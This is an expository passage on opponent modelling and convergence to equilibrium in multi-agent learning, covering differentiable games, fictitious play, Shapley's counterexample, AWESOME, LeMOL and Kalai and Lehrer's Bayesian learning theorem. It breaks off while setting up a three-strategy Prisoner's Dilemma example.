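# Opponent modelling in multi-agent learning and convergence to equilibrium

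## Games, learning agents and what convergence means

Multi-agent learning is the study of two or more agents that improve their behaviour at the same time in a shared environment. The agents may be robots in a swarm, self-driving cars, players in a repeated game, or the two halves of a generative adversarial network, where one network produces images and the other learns to tell them from real ones. Opponent modelling means giving an agent an estimate of another agent's actions, policy (the rule that turns observations into actions), parameters or next learning update. The word "opponent" comes from competitive games, but researchers use it for teammates too. Much of the theory concerns whether these models help or hinder agents in settling at an equilibrium, roughly a combination of behaviours where no agent has reason to change its own if the others keep theirs.

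### Learners as each other's environment

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, assume a stationary environment, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same distribution of results. A second learner breaks that assumption. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with repeated rock-paper-scissors. If one agent favours paper, its opponent learns to favour scissors. The first agent then shifts towards rock, the opponent adapts again, and nothing in the procedure stops this cycle, although the rules of the game never change.

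Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) state the difficulty formally in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. An agent's expected return depends on its own policy and on everyone else's, so when the others update their policies, its return generally changes even if its own policy stays the same. A better score therefore need not mean that the agent has learned anything, and convergence proofs written for a single learner no longer apply. The problem also arises among agents with common interests. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats changes in teammates' policies as a source of the same instability.

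When other agents' behaviour keeps changing, an agent can try to estimate it. Lin and colleagues point to two obstacles. Some of the agent's data come from policies that the opponent no longer uses, and the opponent may also be modelling the agent, so predicting what the opponent will do depends on knowing what it expects the agent to do. To judge whether a model helps despite these obstacles, we need to know how learners behave without one and what they are supposed to converge to.

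### Differentiable games

A differentiable game consists of several players, each with its own parameters and its own loss, a number that the player's learning rule is designed to reduce. (A reward is a loss with the sign reversed.) Each loss is a smooth function of all the players' parameters. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, define smooth as twice continuously differentiable and do not assume that a loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, even in the player's own parameters. This allows the players to be neural networks. *MultiLRSGA* (2026) still uses this framework, but adds the restriction that each player chooses from a bounded convex set.

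The simplest learning rule in such a game is naive learning. Each player computes the gradient of its own loss with respect to its own parameters, treats the other players as fixed, and takes a small step downhill. Stacking these gradients into one list gives the simultaneous gradient, ξ. With two players who control one number each, x and y, and have losses L₁ and L₂,

ξ = (∂L₁/∂x, ∂L₂/∂y).

If θ is all the parameters together and α is the learning rate, one round of naive learning replaces θ with θ − αξ.

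Differentiating ξ once more gives the game Hessian, H, a matrix of the derivatives of each player's gradient with respect to every parameter. Its diagonal blocks contain the derivatives with respect to the player's own parameters. The remaining blocks, which form the matrix H_o, contain the derivatives with respect to other players' parameters, and any rule for anticipating an opponent has to use them. The Hessian of a single loss is symmetric because the order of differentiation makes no difference, but H is usually not symmetric because the entries in opposite off-diagonal blocks come from different players' losses.

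That asymmetry causes much of the trouble. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) splits H into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. In potential games, the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, so the players are in effect descending one shared function and the usual theory of gradient descent applies. If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, the game is called Hamiltonian, after the equations of classical mechanics, and its learners circle. Most games mix the two parts.

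### What the players should converge to

A Nash equilibrium is a point where no player can lower its loss by changing only its own parameters. A local Nash equilibrium requires this only for small changes, and is usually the most one can hope to establish for neural networks. A fixed point of the game is a point where ξ = 0, so naive learners stop updating their parameters. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) note in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* that every local Nash equilibrium is a fixed point, since a player with a non-zero gradient could still lower its loss. Not every fixed point is a local Nash equilibrium, because a player's gradient can also be zero at a maximum of its loss.

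A third notion concerns joint movements. Letcher and colleagues call a fixed point stable if H is positive semi-definite there, meaning that uᵀHu ≥ 0 for every displacement u. If the players are displaced from the fixed point by a small u, the simultaneous gradient is approximately Hu and the naive step is approximately −αHu. The condition therefore means that the step has no component pointing further out. With a single loss and an invertible Hessian, the stable fixed points are exactly the local minima that the second-derivative test detects. A strict saddle is a fixed point where H has an eigenvalue with negative real part, so some small displacements grow under naive learning.

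Nash equilibria can be poor targets. Consider a game in which both players have the loss xy, with one controlling x and the other y. The origin is a global Nash equilibrium, because when either variable is zero, changing the other leaves the loss at zero. But if the players move away from the origin together along the line x = −y, their shared loss falls without limit. Here ξ = (y, x), and H has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), with eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the origin is a strict saddle. A naive step multiplies x + y by 1 − α and x − y by 1 + α. Unless the players start exactly on the line x = y, they leave the equilibrium, and both end up with a lower loss than they would have there.

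Some stable fixed points are not Nash equilibria. In *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) give the example L₁ = x³ + xy, L₂ = −xy. At the origin ξ = 0, and H has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which makes uᵀHu zero for every u, so the origin is a stable fixed point. But with y held at 0, the first player can lower its loss from 0 to x³ by moving to a slightly negative x. They defend the definition of a stable fixed point by arguing that this gain is short-lived, because the xy terms dominate near the origin and the second player's response would punish the move.

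Researchers disagree about whether a point that is not a Nash equilibrium should be a target at all. Mazumdar and colleagues regard points that attract gradient learners without being Nash equilibria as artefacts of the algorithm, of doubtful relevance to the game. Such points are easy to construct, as in the game with losses L₁ = −x²/2 + 2xy and L₂ = y² − 2xy. For α below ½, naive learners that start near the origin spiral into it, even though the first player's loss is then at a maximum in x and any small change the player made alone would reduce it. Mazumdar and colleagues also prove that gradient learners almost surely avoid some Nash equilibria, and find many linear quadratic games, a standard test bed with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, in which policy-gradient learners avoid a global Nash equilibrium.

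The two camps have different goals. Someone who wants strategies that withstand a unilateral deviation has good reason to insist on a Nash equilibrium. A saddle point of a shared loss is clearly a bad place to stop for someone training the components of one system.

### A game in which naive learning fails

Reversing one sign in the shared-loss game gives L₁ = xy and L₂ = −xy, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The origin is the only Nash equilibrium and also a stable fixed point, so on either view the players should reach it.

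Naive learners move away instead. Here ξ = (y, −x), and a step takes (x, y) to (x − αy, y + αx). The squared distance from the origin becomes

(x − αy)² + (y + αx)² = (1 + α²)(x² + y²),

because the cross terms cancel. Every step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + α², from any starting point except the origin itself and for any positive learning rate. With α = 0.1 the players complete a circuit in about 63 steps and finish it 37% further out. With α = 0.01 a circuit takes about 628 steps and adds 3%. A smaller learning rate slows the outward drift and never reverses it.

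In the limit of infinitely small steps, the drift disappears and the players travel in circles. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues explain the circles by a conservation law. The learning dynamics leave ½(x² + y²) unchanged, much as a frictionless mechanical system conserves energy. Each finite step increases this quantity slightly. The equilibrium exists and is unique, and each player's gradient is exact. The players still fail to converge because each player's step changes the slope of the loss that the other is descending.

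No player in this game has an opponent model, so learning can fail to converge without one. The failure also occurs with rules other than plain gradient steps. *Follow the regularized leader* is a family of rules in which a player picks the strategy that would have done best so far, with a penalty that discourages extreme choices. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves that the continuous-time version is recurrent in two-player zero-sum games whose equilibrium gives every action some probability. From almost every starting point, play keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it began, so it never converges.

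Experiments have found similar results. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of naive learners on an endlessly repeated version of this game, in 50 runs. The learners drifted into nearly deterministic policies, which are easy to exploit, and the measured rate of equilibrium play at the end of training was zero.

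All four games above have a fixed point at the origin, and they show that we can infer little about naive learning from the labels alone.

| Losses | Nash equilibrium? | Stable fixed point? | Naive learners starting nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ = L₂ = xy | Yes | No, a strict saddle | Leave, and both losses fall |
| L₁ = xy, L₂ = −xy | Yes | Yes | Spiral outwards |
| L₁ = x³ + xy, L₂ = −xy | No | Yes | Spiral outwards |
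| L₁ = −x²/2 + 2xy, L₂ = y² − 2xy | No | No | Spiral inwards if α < ½ |

"Stable" is thus a slightly misleading name. When the inequality is strict (uᵀHu > 0 for every non-zero u) and α is small enough, naive learners that start near a stable point are guaranteed to converge to it. In the second and third games, uᵀHu is exactly zero at the origin, and naive learning fails there.

### The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma

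Zero-sum games leave no room for cooperation. The standard game for studying it is the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD), in which two players meet over and over and each time choose to cooperate or defect. Foerster and colleagues use these rewards per round, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

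Defecting earns a player one point more in the current round, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Repetition changes this, because a player can make its future behaviour depend on what the other has done. Players discount future rewards by a factor γ per round, which Foerster and colleagues set to 0.96.

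To turn the IPD into a differentiable game, researchers usually restrict players to memory-one strategies, which react only to the previous round. Five probabilities describe such a strategy: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. Two such strategies determine the probability of moving from any outcome to any other, and *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* gives these probabilities in a four-by-four table. For instance, if both players cooperated last time, the chance that both do so again is the product of their probabilities of cooperating after mutual cooperation. Researchers can use this table to calculate each player's exact discounted return as a smooth function of ten numbers, five per player. A learner can then follow exact gradients, so sampling noise cannot explain the results.

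Two equilibria of this game matter most here. In the first, both players always defect, and each has an average loss of 2 per round. Neither can reduce its loss by changing strategy alone, since cooperating with a player who always defects only adds a point to the loss for that round. In the second, both play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other's previous move, and each has an average loss of 1 per round.

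Tit-for-tat is an equilibrium because steady cooperation, which loses 1 per round, is the best reply to it. Permanent defection loses 0 in the first round and 2 in every later round, which averages 2γ when rounds are weighted by the discount factor γ. Alternating between defection and cooperation loses 0 and 3 in turn, with a weighted average of 3γ/(1 + γ). Both averages exceed 1 whenever γ is above ½, and at γ = 0.96 they are 1.92 and about 1.47.

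These are two of infinitely many equilibria, by the folk theorem. Even for memory-one strategies alone, *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity* gives conditions on the payoffs and the discount factor for the existence of five separate classes of equilibrium. Tit-for-tat is also more fragile than its loss of 1 suggests because, unlike always defecting, it is vulnerable to occasional mistakes. One mistake sets off a run of retaliation, and *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* puts the long-run cooperation rate of two tit-for-tat players at one half, however rare the mistakes.

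### Kinds of convergence

Claims that a method "converges" can differ in which starting points they cover. Local convergence means learners reach a point if they start close enough to it, though a local theorem may not specify how close. Global convergence means they settle at some point wherever they start.

With a single loss, global convergence is reasonable to expect. As Letcher (2020) explains in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, gradient descent with a small enough step converges to a point of zero gradient from any starting point if the loss grows without limit as the parameters do and meets mild regularity requirements. Every step lowers the loss, so the loss measures progress. A game with several losses has no such common measure. A step that lowers one player's loss may raise another's, and even the size of ξ need not shrink, as the bilinear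 game shows. Later impossibility theorems build on this absence to prove that whole classes of methods cannot guarantee global convergence in games.

Convergence claims also differ in whether the players' behaviour converges or only their beliefs about one another. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) discusses an example in which only the beliefs converge. Two players choose A or B, and each earns 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. Both use fictitious play, which means that each expects the opponent to choose A and B as often as it has in the past, and plays the best response. If both begin with a slight expectation that the other will play B, both play A. Each then thinks A more likely, so both switch to B, and they keep alternating together. The frequencies of each player's choices, and so the other's beliefs, approach half A and half B. These are the probabilities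 in the game's mixed equilibrium, where both players randomise. Yet the players match in every round and earn nothing, whereas two players who randomised in this way would earn ½ on average.

In *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) concluded from cases like this that converging frequencies are the wrong test of whether players have learned a mixed equilibrium. They proposed a stricter test, that the probabilities with which players choose their actions in each round (their intended behaviour) should converge.

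A standard result for zero-sum games is that when players use no-regret rules, which do as well in the long run as the best single action in hindsight, their average play over time approaches equilibrium. Play from round to round, however, commonly cycles. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez and Sim, 2021) discusses both findings and shows that if the payoffs vary periodically, time averages can fail to converge even when the equilibrium stays the same.

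Steady play can also rest on false beliefs. Fudenberg and Levine point out that players who see only the moves actually made can keep misjudging how an opponent would respond to a move that nobody tries, and so settle at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium.

### Three outcomes that look alike

When agents with opponent models do not end up at the equilibrium an observer had in mind, any of three things may have happened.

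The equilibrium may no longer be a fixed point of the learning rule. One can test for this by placing the agents at the equilibrium and applying a single update. Naive learners stay there because ξ is zero. Agents whose rule adds a term to ξ stay only if that term is also zero. Letcher and colleagues prove that the added term is not zero in general for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a rule that accounts for a player's influence on its opponent's next learning step. If the agents move away, the opponent-modelling rule is the cause, since naive learners would have stayed there in the same game.

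Alternatively, the equilibrium is still a resting point, but the learners never reach it. They may diverge, with parameters that grow without bound, as naive learners do in the bilinear game. They may also cycle, which in Letcher's usage means that the parameters stay bounded without converging, whether or not they repeat exactly. If agents with opponent models fail to converge, that does not by itself show that the models caused the failure. The fair comparison is with naive learning on the same game from the same starting points, and in many games the naive learners do no better.

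In the remaining case, the agents converge to a different equilibrium, as Foerster and colleagues found in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Over 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners finished with an average reward of −1.98 per round, almost exactly the value of mutual defection, while pairs of LOLA agents finished at −1.06, close to the value of tit-for-tat. Measured by distance from the point that naive learners reach, LOLA would count as a failure, even though its agents' losses were little more than half as large. A convergence theorem cannot settle which result is preferable, because always defecting and tit-for-tat are both equilibria, so one has to compare the losses.

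## Models of what an opponent does

A naive learner follows the gradient of its own loss and keeps no record of the other players. The obvious improvement is to observe an opponent's actions, form an estimate from them and respond to that estimate. Whether this helps depends on what the agent estimates and on whether the opponent's behaviour stays the same long enough for the estimate to be accurate.

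### What an agent can estimate

Albrecht and Stone's survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) sorts the methods into families such as policy reconstruction, type-based reasoning, plan recognition and recursive reasoning. Sorting them by the quantity they estimate is more useful for studying convergence, because to estimate each quantity the agent must treat something about the opponent as fixed.

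| Estimated quantity | What the agent must observe | What it treats as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Action frequencies | The opponent's past actions | One probability per action, whatever happened before |
| Policy conditioned on history | Past actions and the situations that preceded them | The rule linking situations to actions |
| One type from a known set | Past actions | The type, which must be in the set or close to a member of it |
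| Learned embedding | Many training opponents, then a sample of the current one's behaviour | The range of opponents, so that new ones resemble old ones |
| Policy parameters | The parameters themselves, or enough actions to infer them | The form of the policy, such as a network's architecture |
| Course of learning | Complete learning runs of similar opponents | The way the opponent learns, but not its policy |

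Modelling the wrong quantity can make an agent play badly even when the opponent's strategy never changes. Suppose an agent in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma meets a tit-for-tat player and models it by action frequencies. If the opponent has cooperated in three of five rounds, the model gives a 60% chance of cooperation in the next. Defecting is the best response to any fixed chance of cooperation, so the agent defects. Tit-for-tat copies it, and both players keep defecting. A model conditioned on the agent's own previous move would show that cooperation brings cooperation in return, but it needs more data. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a model that looks back k rounds has to cover 4ᵏ situations, and the agent can learn how the opponent responds in a situation only by reaching it.

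Agents that choose among types usually give each type a probability and update it by Bayes' rule after every move. An embedding replaces the list of types with a short vector that a neural network computes from observed behaviour. Papoudakis and colleagues describe how researchers train such a network to predict an opponent's actions or returns, then feed the vector to the agent's policy as an extra input. They also describe a method by Raileanu and colleagues that needs no second network. The agent runs its own policy with its goal and the opponent's swapped, and adjusts its guess at the opponent's goal until the output fits the opponent's actions. This works only if the opponent pursues its goal roughly as the agent would.

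Estimates of policy parameters matter mainly to methods that differentiate through the opponent's updates. For the basic problem of convergence, action frequencies are enough.

### Fictitious play

Fictitious play combines a frequency model with a best response. George Brown introduced it in 1951, and as Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, point out, he meant it as a way to compute equilibria of zero-sum games, with no claim about how anyone learns. If w(a) is the number of times the opponent has played action a, the player estimates the probability of a as

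P(a) = w(a) / Σ w(a′),

where the sum runs over all the opponent's actions. The player then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff against these probabilities, sees what the opponent does, and adds one to the matching count. It needs to know its own payoffs but not the opponent's.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown work through seven rounds of matching pennies, in which player 1 wins when the coins match. Each player starts with made-up counts that act as a prior belief. Player 1 begins as if it had seen 1.5 heads and 2 tails, and player 2 as if it had seen 2 heads and 1.5 tails. The table gives the counts before each round, so each choice follows from the counts in the same row.

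| Round | Player 1's count of player 2 (heads, tails) | Player 2's count of player 1 (heads, tails) | Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, 2 | 2, 1.5 | Tails | Tails | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5, 3 | 2, 2.5 | Tails | Heads | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5, 3 | 2, 3.5 | Tails | Heads | 2 |
| 4 | 3.5, 3 | 2, 4.5 | Heads | Heads | 1 |
| 5 | 4.5, 3 | 3, 4.5 | Heads | Heads | 1 |
| 6 | 5.5, 3 | 4, 4.5 | Heads | Heads | 1 |
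| 7 | 6.5, 3 | 5, 4.5 | Heads | Tails | 2 |

Play moves through the four combinations in runs of 1, 2 and 3 rounds, and continuing the calculation gives runs of 4, 5, 6 and 7. Each run is one round longer than the last but makes up a smaller share of all play. After 100 runs, or 5,050 rounds, the latest run accounts for 2% of play, and player 1 has chosen heads 51% of the time. The frequencies approach one half, the equilibrium probability. The players never randomise, so anyone who knew the rule could predict every move.

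### Shapley's game

Shapley (1963), in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, showed that in some games frequencies do not converge like this. His counterexample has three actions per player. One version is rock-paper-scissors with altered payoffs: the winner of a round gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 for a tie. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time.

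Suppose player 1 is playing rock and player 2 scissors. Player 2's count of rock rises until paper becomes its best response. Player 1 then loses until its count of paper is high enough to make scissors its best response. Player 2 then switches to rock, player 1 to paper, player 2 to scissors, and player 1 back to rock, which completes a cycle of six runs. From the starting beliefs that Shoham and Leyton-Brown use, the first seven runs last 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 17 and 26 rounds, if an indifferent player keeps its current action.

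We can work out the growth rate from player 1's counts. Player 2 plays paper in runs 2 and 3, rock in runs 4 and 5, and scissors in run 6. Ignoring fractions of a round, run 2 ends when the counts of paper and scissors are equal, say at c. Run 3 raises paper to c + r₃, where r₃ is the length of that run. Run 4 ends when rock catches up with paper, and run 5 raises rock further, to c + r₃ + r₅. Run 6 ends when scissors, still at c, catches up with rock. It must therefore last r₃ + r₅ rounds. The same argument applies to every later run, so

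rₙ = rₙ₋₁ + rₙ₋₃.

The ratio of each run's length to that of the one before tends to about 1.466, the solution of θ³ = θ² + 1 and the constant that Shapley reports. A full cycle of six runs therefore lasts almost ten times as long as the previous cycle. When a run ends, it makes up about 32% of all play so far, however long the game has lasted, so each new run shifts the frequencies substantially. In matching pennies, that share shrinks to zero. Shapley shows that the frequencies circle the equilibrium at a distance, and that how players choose between equally good replies makes no difference. He suggests that failure to converge requires elements of both coordination and competition. This game has both, since both players want to avoid ties but each wants to win.

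Fictitious play does not converge here, but both players earn more in the cycle than they would at equilibrium. They never tie in the cycle, so their combined payoff is 1 per round. At equilibrium they tie a third of the time, and their combined payoff averages ⅔. Once the pattern sets in, each player's average payoff to date swings between about 0.41 and 0.59, always above the expected equilibrium payoff of ⅓.

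The failure also depends on where the players start. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, simulated a version of Shapley's game that pays 2 for a win, 1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. After a million rounds from Shapley's starting point, player 2 had chosen one action 82% of the time and another 2%. Starting both players with equilibrium beliefs did not help. But 33,403 of 100,000 random starting points led within 100,000 rounds to action frequencies from which neither player could gain more than 0.0001 by deviating.

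### Where fictitious play converges

Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, lists the main classes of games for which researchers have proved that fictitious play converges: two-player zero-sum games, potential games, games in which all players have the same payoffs, and games in which one player has two actions and the other any number. The last class excludes certain degenerate payoffs, because some ties between payoffs can prevent convergence even in a two-by-two game. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) adds games that players can solve by repeatedly discarding inferior actions, such as the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where fictitious play leads to mutual defection.

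In all these classes, the theorems concern the frequencies of the players' actions. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give two facts that hold in any game. If the frequencies converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. If the players ever choose a pure equilibrium at which each would strictly lose by switching, they repeat it forever, so actual play settles too. Actual play cannot settle in this way on an equilibrium that requires randomising, as matching pennies shows. Even when the frequencies match an equilibrium, the players may not receive its payoffs, because they can alternate in step and miscoordinate in every round.

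In zero-sum games with many equilibria, even the frequencies of actions may never converge. Moon considers a game in which the row player has two actions and the column player three. Against the three columns, the first row gives the row player 1, 0 and ¼, and the second gives 0, 1 and ¼. The column player's equilibrium strategy is to play the third column, and the row player's equilibrium strategies are those that play the first row with probability from ¼ to ¾. Fictitious play brings the row player's frequency towards this interval. Moon proves that in such games, where a player's equilibria fill a region and all of them use every action, the player's frequency cannot converge to a single point if it starts outside the region, whatever the tie-breaking rule.

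Convergence can also be extremely slow. A standard measure of distance from equilibrium in a zero-sum game is the duality gap, the total that the two players could gain by best responding to each other's frequencies. In 1959 Karlin conjectured that after t rounds the gap is at most of order t^(−1/2), the rate produced by runs like those in matching pennies. Daskalakis and Pan refuted this in 2014 for players who break ties in the least helpful way. In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, Wang (2025) found a game with ten actions per player in which no ties occur after the first round and the gap shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3).

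Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extend this to every whole number k ≥ 2, with a game of (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k). They build each game from the previous one by adding actions that let play follow the smaller game for a long stretch, reset the relative scores and start another stretch. Halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds in the game with 20 actions per player and 256 times as many in the game with 76. No single power of t therefore bounds the gap in all zero-sum games. A proof that fictitious play converges may be of little help in predicting how small the gap will be after a realistic number of rounds.

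### Why acting on a model can spoil it

Fictitious play assumes that the opponent draws its actions from a fixed distribution. When both players use it, this assumption is false for both unless the process has already converged. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "moving-target problem" for the general difficulty of learning while other agents are also learning.

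The matching pennies table shows two forms of this problem, delay and feedback. The delay begins at round 7, when player 2 switches to tails but player 1's counts still give a 68% chance of heads. Player 1 keeps playing heads and loses four rounds in a row before its model catches up. The feedback occurs because player 1 acts on its model's prediction of heads. That prediction is correct in rounds 4 to 6, but player 2 responds to player 1's heads in those rounds by switching to tails, which makes the prediction wrong.

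A shorter memory reduces the delay without removing the feedback. For example, if player 1 copies player 2's previous move and player 2 plays the opposite of player 1's, they cycle endlessly through all four combinations of moves. Forgetting does help in other games. In *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, Foster and Young show that rules of the fictitious-play type can fail in certain coordination games, but that players coordinate in the long run with probability one if they eventually forget old actions and occasionally make small random departures from their best response. Randomness can break a pattern in which both players keep adjusting in step, but it can't lead them to agreement where their interests are opposed, because no outcome suits both.

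### AWESOME: adapt to stationary opponents, otherwise retreat

A frequency model is reliable only against a stationary opponent, so an agent could check for stationarity before trusting it. Conitzer and Sandholm built their algorithm AWESOME ("Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium") on this idea.

1. Before play begins, it computes a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game.
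2. It plays its part in that equilibrium for a block of rounds, called an epoch. It then compares every player's action frequencies, including its own, with the equilibrium probabilities. If all the differences are below a threshold, it continues for another epoch.
3. If any difference is too large, it concludes that someone is not playing the equilibrium. It picks one of its own actions at random and plays only that.
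4. After each further epoch, it works out which action would have done best against the frequencies just observed, and switches if the improvement is clear. From the second of these epochs on, it also checks whether anyone's frequencies have moved since the epoch before.
5. If they have moved by more than a threshold, it discards everything it has learned and returns to step 2.

An AWESOME agent checks how often it has played each action because the other players can see this too. If its actions happen to differ too much from its equilibrium strategy by chance, other AWESOME agents will abandon the equilibrium, and the agent must abandon it at the same time to stay synchronized with them.

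Conitzer and Sandholm make the epochs longer and the thresholds tighter over time. If both were fixed, random fluctuation would eventually set off a false alarm, and the agent would never notice a deviation smaller than its threshold. They lengthen the epochs fast enough that, after any restart, there is some chance that no false alarm ever happens again. Since the agent can restart as often as it needs to, it eventually makes an attempt that no false alarm interrupts.

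AWESOME has two guarantees, both with probability one and for any finite number of players and actions. If all the other players eventually settle on fixed strategies, the agent converges to a best response. If all the players use AWESOME, they converge to a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, though not always the equilibrium they computed. Both guarantees concern the strategies that players use in each round, so they meet the stricter standard that Fudenberg and Kreps proposed, which fictitious play fails in matching pennies.

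The agent must know the whole game in advance, including the other players' payoffs, and must be able to compute an equilibrium, which may be infeasible in a large game. All copies of the agent must compute the same equilibrium. During play, the agent needs to see only the other players' actions. Conitzer and Sandholm give no bound on how long convergence takes, and neither guarantee applies to an opponent that keeps learning by some other method.

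Much of the convergence among AWESOME agents comes from this shared preparation. Each agent uses its opponent model mainly to decide when to stop relying on it. The agents also aim only for equilibria of a single round. Conitzer and Sandholm defend this choice on the grounds that such equilibria always exist and do not depend on how players discount the future. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, this choice makes two AWESOME agents certain to end in mutual defection, where they lose twice as much as two tit-for-tat players.

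WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast"), an earlier method by Bowling and Veloso, changes the speed of learning instead. A player takes small gradient steps when it is doing better than an equilibrium strategy would against the opponent's current play, and larger steps when it is doing worse. In matching pennies, naive learners' strategies circle the equilibrium, while WoLF makes them spiral in towards it. According to Conitzer and Sandholm, the theoretical version, WoLF-IGA, has the same two guarantees as AWESOME, but only for two players with two actions each and infinitely small steps. The player must also observe the opponent's action probabilities, so it doesn't have to estimate them.

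### LeMOL: predicting the course of learning

AWESOME adapts to the other players only when their strategies appear stationary. Several deep-learning methods also rely on stable periods, learning a new response each time they detect that the opponent has changed. Davies, Tian and Wang (2020), in *Learning to Model Opponent Learning*, object that opponents have a reason to keep adapting, so an agent may never get the stable period it needs. Their method, LeMOL, trains a neural network on examples to model how the opponent learns.

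LeMOL assumes that the opponent updates its policy once per episode, a short game of fixed length. One recurrent network, a type of network with a memory, compresses everything that happened in an episode into a summary. A second takes these summaries in order and maintains a description of the opponent, which it is trained to update between episodes as the opponent learns. A third processes the current episode, and the model combines its output with the description to predict the opponent's next action. The agent's policy takes that prediction as an input.

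To train the model, Davies and colleagues first record several complete learning runs, in which both agents start untrained and learn against each other. LeMOL requires recordings of similar opponents learning from beginning to end, but not the opponent's learning rule or network architecture.

Davies and colleagues tested LeMOL in Keep-Away, a two-player game with two landmarks. An attacker tries to reach one of them, and a defender has to block the attacker without knowing which landmark is the target. LeMOL controlled the defender. The attacker learned by MADDPG, a method in which the part of each agent that evaluates actions can see all agents' observations and actions during training. Each learning run lasted about 61,000 episodes of 25 steps, and the results were averaged over 15 runs.

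The full LeMOL model predicted the attacker's actions more accurately and more steadily than a version without the network that tracks the attacker's learning. The defender also played better when its predictions were better. A LeMOL defender that had to rely on its predictions, without access to the attacker's policy or observations, performed about as well as a MADDPG defender with full access. With an untrained model, the defender played badly and erratically.

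The results of Davies and colleagues are good evidence that an opponent's learning can be predictable enough to be useful, though they come from one game and one kind of opponent. The study measured the accuracy of predictions and the defender's performance, but did not test whether the two agents approached an equilibrium. Papoudakis and colleagues survey embedding methods that also have reported gains in performance. Accurate predictions and better performance do not show that play converges. In Shapley's game, play follows a simple rule, so an observer could predict nearly every move, and the players earn more than they would at equilibrium, yet the frequencies of their moves never settle.

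## Bayesian prediction and convergence to equilibrium

The players in Shapley's game keep predicting badly because fictitious play cannot represent an opponent that follows a pattern. A Bayesian player can do better by reasoning about types, as some of the agents above do, where each type is a complete strategy for the repeated game. It starts with probabilities over the types, called its prior, and plays a best response to its current beliefs. If two such players come to predict each other well, their play should be close to a Nash equilibrium, since an equilibrium consists of best responses to accurate predictions. It is harder to establish whether players who optimise will ever come to predict each other well.

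### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave conditions under which they will. The players repeat the same game forever, see all the moves and discount future payoffs. A strategy specifies the probability of each action after every possible history. The theorem has three premises:

1. Each player knows its own payoffs, though not necessarily anyone else's.
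2. Each player's strategy maximises its expected discounted payoff, given its beliefs about the others' strategies.
3. Any set of infinite histories that has positive probability under the players' actual strategies also has positive probability under each player's beliefs.

The condition on beliefs is called absolute continuity. A stronger condition, which is easier to check, is that each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use.

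A grain of truth is enough for good prediction. Suppose a player's prior gives positive probability w to the opponent's true strategy. The player then assigns any history at least w times its true probability, so the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the assigned one never exceeds ln(1/w). This logarithm is a sum with one term per round, and each term's expected value measures the error in that round's prediction. Over the infinite game, the expected errors add up to at most ln(1/w), so they shrink to zero.

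Under the theorem's assumptions, after enough rounds, the probabilities of the possible continuations of play are close to those of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. According to *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997), play converges to that of an exact Nash equilibrium under a weaker measure of closeness.

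The players' strategies need not form an equilibrium, because players can hold the false beliefs about untried moves that Fudenberg and Levine describe. Kalai and Lehrer therefore construct different strategies that produce almost the same play. As Nachbar describes it, they replace what the opponent would do in situations that never arise with what the player believes it would do. Each player's strategy is then an optimal response to the other's. The construction is more complicated with more than two players.

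### A Prisoner's Dilemma with three strategies

Suppose two players play the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with the losses used earlier and a discount factor of 0.96. Each believes that the other is using one of three strategies. The prior probability is 50% for "always defect" and 30% for "grim trigger", which cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects forever. The remaining 20% is for "stop after three", which plays grim trigger for three rounds and then defects forever.

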